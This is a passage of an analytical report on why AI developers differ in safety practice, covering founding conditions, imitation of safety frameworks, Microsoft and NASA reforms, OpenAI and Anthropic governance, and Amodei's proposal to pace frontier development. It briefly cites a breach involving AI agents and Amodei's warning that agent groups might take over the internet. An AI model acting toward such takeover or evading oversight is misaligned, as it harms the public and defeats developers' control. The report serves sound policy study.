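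This fits the theory poorly. Musk had warned about AI for a decade, he still controls the company, and it is only three years old, so a founding concern for safety had little time to fade and no new leader to remove it. A defender of imprinting could reply that the imprint was Musk's way of running companies, with fast construction and personal control, and that talk of safety was never part of how people at xAI worked. That may well be right, since the Stanford researchers asked founders how they meant to hire and control people, not what their mission was. But reclassifying xAI only after seeing its grade would make the theory impossible to disprove.

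### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta rose from sixth to fourth on the safety index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Their participation in the index's survey also reversed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the December 2025 edition was the first in which five companies answered the survey. Those five included xAI but not Meta. In 2026, Meta answered and xAI did not. Some of Meta's credit for its whistleblowing policy depends on information it gave in the survey.

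Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, and the reviewers noticed a different attitude to the risks of advanced AI after the company reshuffled its leaders. That would fit a new sensitive period better than an imprint from 2013. Meta became more careful about some risks and less open at around the same time, so the reorganization seems to have weakened the founding habit of openness while allowing a practice the founders never had. The reviewers still marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticizing it.

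DeepSeek kept to its founding aim of openness more faithfully, but its openness about weights did not extend to safety. It has no published safety framework, and on the transparency index it scored zero for monitoring its model after release and for data on how people use it. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek and Alibaba the same mark on 88 of the 100 items. DeepSeek is a young company owned by a hedge fund and Alibaba is an online retail giant, so their corporate origins can hardly explain the resemblance, but their shared surroundings might. Both began releasing language models in China in 2023, which could have left an imprint, but both also work under the same Chinese rules today.

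### Rival explanations

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. Competition can explain this shared retreat, but if all four developers face similar pressure, it can't explain why Anthropic received a C+ and Meta a D+.

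Company size does not explain the difference in conduct. Meta is far larger and richer than Anthropic, and xAI has SpaceX's money behind it. Money may still matter for small companies, which cannot afford large testing teams.

The type of customer a company serves explains its transparency score better than its founding conditions do. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that serve mainly consumers. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and can demand answers before it signs a contract. Amazon is one exception, since it sells its models to businesses but scored only 39. Anthropic and OpenAI serve both businesses and consumers, but Anthropic depends more on business customers, which might account for some of its 11-point lead over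 OpenAI.

Regulation has influenced the rankings less than one might expect. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has the strictest rules, and it came last on the safety index. But the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could impose fines, so later editions will be a better test. In China, binding rules and technical standards cover much of what voluntary policies cover elsewhere, so Chinese companies look less active on an index that rewards voluntary documents.

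The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for imitation. Of the companies that eventually signed the Seoul summit's commitments, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework before the summit in May 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the commitments drew on those three frameworks. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives their deadline as the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks or drafts that month, although they were founded decades apart and for different purposes.

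By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework, nine of them having followed the first three. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the other eight did not, including all three Chinese signatories it names. Political pressure also helped, since governments had organized the summit, but nobody could fine a company for missing the deadline.

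The three companies that wrote frameworks first were the ones whose founders had worried about AI from the beginning. The frameworks then spread mostly as documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria and gave them low scores, finding many commitments too vague to show what a company would do. On the safety index, the three original frameworks earned between a C and a B-, while Meta's got a C- and xAI's a D. Founding conditions may therefore explain who invents a practice better than they explain who adopts it later.

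Founders also choose structures that suit aims they already hold. If Anthropic behaves carefully, the cause could be its legal structure, its early habits or the same seven founders still making the decisions. Musk provides a partial comparison because he helped found both OpenAI and xAI and gave fear of AI as a reason each time. OpenAI scored more than three times as high as xAI. His concern alone evidently did not determine how either company would behave, but he left OpenAI's board in 2018, so the companies have also had different leaders since then.

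### How little nine companies can show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the first three places among the nine companies on the safety index, which would happen in only one of 84 random rankings. The evidence is weaker if xAI also belongs in the safety group. The group's four members then rank first, second, third and seventh, and about one in 18 random rankings would place them at least that high. On the transparency index, the original three rank fourth, fifth and seventh out of 13, and 23% of random rankings would match or beat that result.

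Even the impressive result cannot show that founding conditions are the cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make the most capable models, so the result fits equally well with a theory that leading developers attract the most scrutiny. The three are also not independent cases, because OpenAI was founded partly in reaction to DeepMind's sale and Anthropic came out of OpenAI. The transparency index gives OpenAI and Anthropic the same mark on 85 items, but OpenAI also matches both Google and Amazon on 78, so its shared history with Anthropic adds only a little to the agreement.

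Another problem with sorting companies by their founding purpose is that companies retell their founding stories to suit the present. A company that now takes safety seriously has good reason to say it always did. OpenAI's tax filings are useful because they are dated. In its filing for 2023, the company described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity," without any need to make a financial return. Its filing for 2024 omitted both the word "safely" and the reference to financial return. A researcher who relied on the later wording would describe the founding somewhat differently.

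### A better test

Dated internal procedures would be much better evidence than scores or stories. A researcher could collect each company's release procedures from its first year and from when it had 300 and 3,000 staff, then remove the names. People who do not know the companies could then record who could stop a launch, how long testers had and what evidence they needed. Meeting minutes and launch calendars would show whether anyone had stopped a launch.

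The explanations predict different patterns in such records. If imprinting matters most, companies that started out stricter than others should remain so as they all grow, even after their founders leave. If imitation matters most, companies' procedures should converge within months of one company publishing a new one. If competition matters most, testing time should shrink when a rival is about to launch. If regulation matters most, changes should cluster before legal deadlines.

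Getting the records would be the hard part. Lawsuits have already made some of OpenAI's early emails public, and auditors or regulators could obtain more. The Stanford researchers asked for much less, and fewer than half of the companies they approached agreed to take part. At that rate, a study of the nine developers on the safety index would include only four. Its researchers could still follow dozens of separate practices inside each developer and learn which kinds last, even if they could not tell which kinds of founder make them last.

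## When reform is still possible

At the company whose Thursday meeting has become a ceremony, a new head of testing wants the meeting to stop launches again. She needs a better procedure that staff could start using soon, people who know how to run it, and someone with the authority to impose it on managers whose launches it will delay. Even then, she may not succeed until an accident, a merger or some other event interrupts the routine, because everyone she has to persuade is busy with the next model.

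These four conditions are an inference from the research and cases below, and nobody has tested them as a set. They help explain why reforms fail in different ways. After an accident, a company with no alternative ready will pause and then go back to what it did before. If it has an alternative but nobody trained to carry it out, the new rule will be written down but not followed. And if nobody has the authority to enforce the rule, the company will follow it only until the first important launch.

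### Short windows and long-serving founders

In *Windows of Opportunity* (1994), the management researchers Marcie Tyre and Wanda Orlikowski studied when people adapt a new technology to their work at a maker of precision metal parts, a software firm and a university. Users made most of their changes in short bursts rather than steadily as they gained experience. Across about 40 projects at the manufacturer, more than half of the adaptation took place in roughly the first three months. After that it nearly stopped, even where serious problems remained.

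The windows closed because managers wanted output, the engineers who had installed the equipment moved to other projects, and users built habits around its faults and stopped expecting anything better. Later bursts of change came when a disruption, such as a breakdown or the arrival of another new machine, gave people a chance to fix things they had put up with for months.

AI developers introduce new models every few months, so they may get more of these windows for change than a factory does. OpenAI made most of its announced repairs within about five weeks of discovering its part in the Hugging Face breach. If AI developers behave like the manufacturer, anything OpenAI didn't change that autumn will probably stay the same until the next disruption. Staff can also use a window to drop a good practice, as when a team skips a week of testing for one rushed launch and then learns to manage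 without it.

Founders could help or hinder reform. The Stanford firms were more likely to change their blueprint after hiring an outside chief executive, which suggests that founders resist change. Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Boards often replace a founder because they already want change, so comparing firms that replaced their founder with firms that didn't can mislead. Kim and Kim therefore compared start-ups whose founders had died prematurely with similar ones whose founders were still there.

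Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* describes Kim and Kim's study of 33,000 American start-ups between 1990 and 2015, which counted a move to a new location or industry as a change. Losing a founder made such a change about 24% less likely. The effect was larger in recessions and smaller when the founder had long experience in the same industry. Kim and Kim infer that founders usually help a firm change because they can bring together the necessary people and money, though some founders defend the status quo.

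The two studies can both be right, because moving to another city differs greatly from changing how a company controls its staff. An outside chief executive also usually arrives with a mandate, whereas a death leaves a position empty. Founders still lead OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. They could probably order a reform more easily than their successors could, but also cancel it just as easily.

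### Microsoft after 2002

In 2001, two self-spreading programs, Code Red and Nimda, used flaws in Microsoft's software to infect hundreds of thousands of computers. Microsoft's security program began in January 2002, when co-founder Bill Gates wrote to every employee, telling them to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose. A safer way to write software was already available, because Microsoft's specialists knew which programming errors let attackers in and had written a manual on avoiding them.

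In February 2002, Microsoft's Windows division stopped work on new features while about 8,500 people took security training and searched the existing code for flaws. Managers had planned for one month, but the work took two and cost about $100 million. In 2004, Microsoft made a procedure called the Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most of its products. Engineers had to take regular training, and a central security team had to review each product before release, so product managers could no longer decide alone when their software was ready.

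Microsoft counted 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in the product's first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. The company had an interest in a favorable comparison, but other software makers copied the procedure, which suggests they thought it worked.

The training and checklists lasted longer than the authority behind them. In 2014, Microsoft broke up the group that had run the program and moved its staff into other divisions. In 2021, it stopped replacing certain cryptographic keys by hand after the process contributed to an outage, and it had no automatic system to take over. Two years later, hackers linked to China used a key from 2016 to read the email of senior American officials. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate" and recalled Gates's memo. Microsoft then tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.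 Nobody has shown that breaking up the group caused the breach, but the company had put convenience ahead of security, which Gates had forbidden.

### NASA after two accidents

NASA had more time for its reforms. After the *Challenger* accident, it grounded the shuttle for 32 months. Engineers redesigned the booster joint and added a third O-ring, and a new safety office reported directly to the head of the agency. The schedule also eased. NASA had planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but President Reagan took commercial satellites off the shuttle, which removed much of the reason for flying so often. The shuttle then completed 87 consecutive flights without losing a crew.

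On February 1, 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers never obtained them. The investigation board found that NASA's safety offices got their money from the programs they checked, so the people doing the safety work had never had the full independence promised in 1986. The shuttle's budget had also lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while managers tried to meet a tight deadline for the space station.

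The second reform went further. NASA gave engineers outside the shuttle program authority over technical standards and exceptions to them, trained mission managers in simulated emergencies, and had crews inspect the heat shield in orbit. When foam broke off again in July 2005, the agency grounded the shuttle for another year. Before the next flight, its chief engineer and its head of safety both advised against launching. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Their objection had reached the person in charge, whereas the engineers' doubts in 1986 never reached NASA's top officials.

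The shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* and retired in 2011 without another fatal accident. Even if each flight had carried a 1-in-100 risk of a fatal accident, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about 80%, so the flights alone are weak evidence of reform. NASA's decision about a Boeing capsule in 2024 is better evidence. After several of the capsule's thrusters failed, NASA brought it back empty and left its two astronauts on the space station for months. The agency's leaders cited both shuttle accidents as reasons. They also had another way to bring the astronauts home, in a SpaceX capsule.

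AI developers lack some of what made these reforms possible. Microsoft dominated desktop software and could stop work for two months without losing many customers. During NASA's long groundings, no rival American spacecraft could carry its crews. The leading AI developers, however, are often only months apart. Microsoft and NASA also understood the immediate fault and could fix it. An AI developer can reform how it decides on a launch, by lengthening its tests and giving someone a veto, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable model will behave well.

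### Changes of control at OpenAI

A struggle over who controls a company can interrupt its routine, but an interruption is only one of the four conditions for reform. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal authority to do so, but they had not prepared the staff or Microsoft, gave few reasons, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered jobs to all of them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

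*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers an explanation based on "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the way public companies gradually give up social commitments. A bidder can offer to buy a company and raise its profits by abandoning a principle. A small shareholder may dislike the plan but sells because she knows her vote will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore abandon the principle before any bidder appears.

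OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders to fear, but the *Harvard* chapter argues that it was threatened by "superstakeholders," employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. OpenAI's employees had been expecting to sell shares to an investment firm. The sale went through in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft supplied the computing power OpenAI needed and had a claim on its profits. The chapter describes its account as partly speculation, and employees may simply have trusted Altman more than a board that would not explain itself.

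As one remedy, the chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and avoids accidents. However, the goals would be hard to measure, and employees usually receive their shares within about three years, while some dangers may take longer to appear. The chapter also considers borrowing money at low interest under a contract that turns the debt into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders would have a reason to protect the mission, because the new shares would leave them owning a smaller part of the company. But this requires lenders willing to accept a low return.

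The attorneys general of California and Delaware were in a stronger position in 2025 than the board had been in 2023. Both could challenge OpenAI's reorganization, because a charity's assets have to serve its charitable purpose. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because the investor SoftBank could cut its funding if the company had not reorganized by the end of the year. In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed a structure that would end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the two offices.

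In October 2025, the attorneys general let OpenAI's reorganization go ahead on several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including stopping a release. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

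These terms mainly required OpenAI to leave the existing nonprofit and its committee in charge, so they did not depend on persuading staff to follow a new leader or learn a new way of working. The attorneys general can preserve the committee's power to stop a launch, but they cannot make its members use that power or tell them when a model is too dangerous.

### Anthropic's trust and the stock market

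Anthropic's founders tried to protect the company's mission with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects most of the directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic. In the original design, as the *Harvard* chapter describes it, they serve one-year terms and choose one another's successors. The chapter identifies a weakness in how their duty could be enforced, because a trust that exists for a purpose, unlike an ordinary trust, has no beneficiaries who can sue a negligent trustee. Anthropic's legal advisers said that the company and large, long-standing shareholders could sue. Shareholders would have good reason to sue trustees who cost them money, but little reason to sue over a dangerous launch that was profitable.

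The law scholars Fried and Reiter think the trustees could cause harm by using their power. They call such people self-appointed mission guardians, who decide how much of the investors' profit to give up for the mission. They know of only one earlier example, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board kept authority over the social mission when Unilever bought the company in 2000. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Several American states' funds sold investments in Unilever in protest, and Unilever transferred the Israeli business to a local company that went on selling there. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. In their view, this risk can explain why Anthropic let a large enough majority of investors remove its guardians.

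The case for guardians is that people outside the company can suffer if something goes wrong. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, the patients have no shares and no vote, so it makes sense to give a veto to people who do not profit from the launch. Investors also knew about the trust when they bought their shares. Ben & Jerry's is a single case about a political dispute, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt investors too. Foundations control many successful companies in Europe, including the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, and research reviewed in the *Harvard* chapter finds that such companies are fairly profitable and good at keeping to their mission. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. Trustees who serve for only a year at a time may not think that way, and two of Anthropic's first five had left and not been replaced when the chapter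 appeared.

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Nolan reports that it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion nine days later. The founders hold a majority of the general votes, so a bidder could hardly take over the company against their will. The mechanism Hart and Zingales describe is therefore a small danger for now.

Superstakeholders may be a bigger obstacle to reform. Anthropic's employees can now watch the value of their shares change every minute, and its suppliers of computing power are also investors. But employees who have sold some of their shares can better afford to object or resign. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next model. That is mildly encouraging, but one morning of trading cannot show how patient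 investors would be if caution began to reduce sales.

### What employees asked for in 2026

In 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the company brought back their chief executive. By 2026, many employees across the industry were using their influence to ask for caution. In July, 1,171 of them signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down or any government to set a limit.

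The letter's request was modest and therefore easy to support. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, so the letter had support among company leaders. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, added that he would like AI developers to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

Employees got more definite results inside OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that the best researchers have great influence over their employers because they are so scarce that some have received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation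 to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI told Curi that its positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

These campaigns only partly fit the superstakeholder argument. The *Harvard* chapter was right that employees could overrule a company's formal leaders, but it predicted that owning shares would make them push for profit. Employee influence is also an unreliable protection, because it works only while employees agree with one another and have job offers elsewhere, and none of these campaigns gave them the right to stop a launch.

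### The slowdown proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that AI developers slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Amodei argued for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. His proposal would let developers keep training models, but they would take long enough to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

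Altman supported the idea and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The next step was harder because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Amodei therefore wanted a waiver from the US government. At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

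| What Amodei asked for | What others agreed to | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees | Altman promised to match it; companies in the accord promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators | METR has this access at Anthropic |
| Common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies | Voluntary controls and audits | Amodei has proposed a federal law; Anthropic has adopted a short waiting period by itself |
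| Coordination with authoritarian governments, with ways to check compliance | The White House took steps toward a US–China hotline for AI incidents | No common limit on pace |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published in November, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the missing evidence mattered to its conclusions. That is a better arrangement than METR had with OpenAI for GPT-5, when readers could not tell whether anything was missing.

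Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

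Amodei's proposed law would set that waiting period at 60 to 90 days. If a developer finished four such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research for 56 days a year, or about 15% of the time. A 90-day wait would keep it out for 360 days, so the developer could hardly ever use its newest model to help build the next one. The developer could still use older models, though, and a small improvement might not count as advancing the frontier.

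In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that if humans lose control after six more generations of models, the waits would delay that loss by only 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. In the essay that Häggström criticizes, Amodei had already argued that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it down.

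### Caution without trust

Amodei's strategy depends on other companies following Anthropic's example. He calls this a race to the top, and his second essay describes one way it works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to please Anthropic. He also objects that to lead by example, Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race too.

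Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote in a letter to former colleagues that it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*. He thought AI developers needed communication and shared standards, and that Anthropic's hostility to competitors could make the whole field less safe.

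Both can be right about different practices. Safety frameworks spread among rivals who did not trust one another, because publishing a document takes little effort and helps developers recruit and deal with governments. A pause requires more trust. Suppose two developers each gain 10 points if both pause, while one that pauses alone loses 20. A developer that carries on while its rival pauses gains 5, and if neither pauses, nothing changes. Both prefer a joint pause, but each should pause only if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to do so.

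Developers need less trust in each other if outside evaluators can inspect their work. If evaluators would quickly reveal that a rival had carried on, a developer that paused alone could resume work sooner and might lose only 5 points. Pausing would then make sense whenever the chance that the rival also pauses is above 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why rival companies may need to let evaluators in before they can agree on pace. A six-week delay at Anthropic may make its next model safer, but OpenAI has little reason to copy the delay unless it can check that the work stopped.

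### Reforming release review, red-teaming and publication

The three practices need different reforms, and an AI developer could begin some of them without waiting for its rivals. The proposals in the table are inferences from the cases in this and earlier sections.

| | Release review | Red-teaming | Publication norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reform would require | A named person who can refuse a launch, a minimum testing period and a record of refusals | Early access, time to retest after repairs, freedom to publish and a written answer to every serious finding | A list of safety results the company will always publish, and written grounds for withholding other research |
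| Who could order it | The chief executive or board; at OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee; legislators | The head of safety or chief executive; governments, for access by outsiders | The head of research or chief executive; legislators, for safety results |
| Main cost | Lost sales and a smaller lead over rivals | Testers, computing power and some secrecy | Ideas that help rivals, and embarrassment |
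| What would make it hard to reverse | A legal duty and a decision-maker who does not profit from the launch | Multi-year contracts and customers who expect the results | Publication rights in employment contracts and a legal duty to disclose |

Better red-teaming would cost the least. A hundred experts working full-time for a month at $200 an hour would cost about $3.2 million. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, delaying a model that would raise sales by 5% would cost about $83 million a month. So managers may well pay for excellent testing but refuse to wait for the results. A new head of testing should therefore ask for the minimum testing period first, while people still remember the last accident clearly.

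A chief executive could change a publication norm with one message to staff, so this reform is also the easiest to undo. Researchers could protect it by insisting that their contracts include the right to publish safety results. To take that right back, the company would have to renegotiate with hundreds of employees individually.

A company could deliberately use the same feedback loops that once locked in quick launches to lock in release review. If it never announces a date before the review ends, its sales staff and customers will learn to allow time for the review. If business customers require the reviewer's signature in their contracts, a manager who wants to skip the review will have to explain why to them as well. Each launch that follows the procedure then makes departing from it next time more awkward. But the company would have to set this up while someone still has the authority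 to delay a launch, and it would have to update the tests regularly, or it would lock in a review that no longer fits its models.
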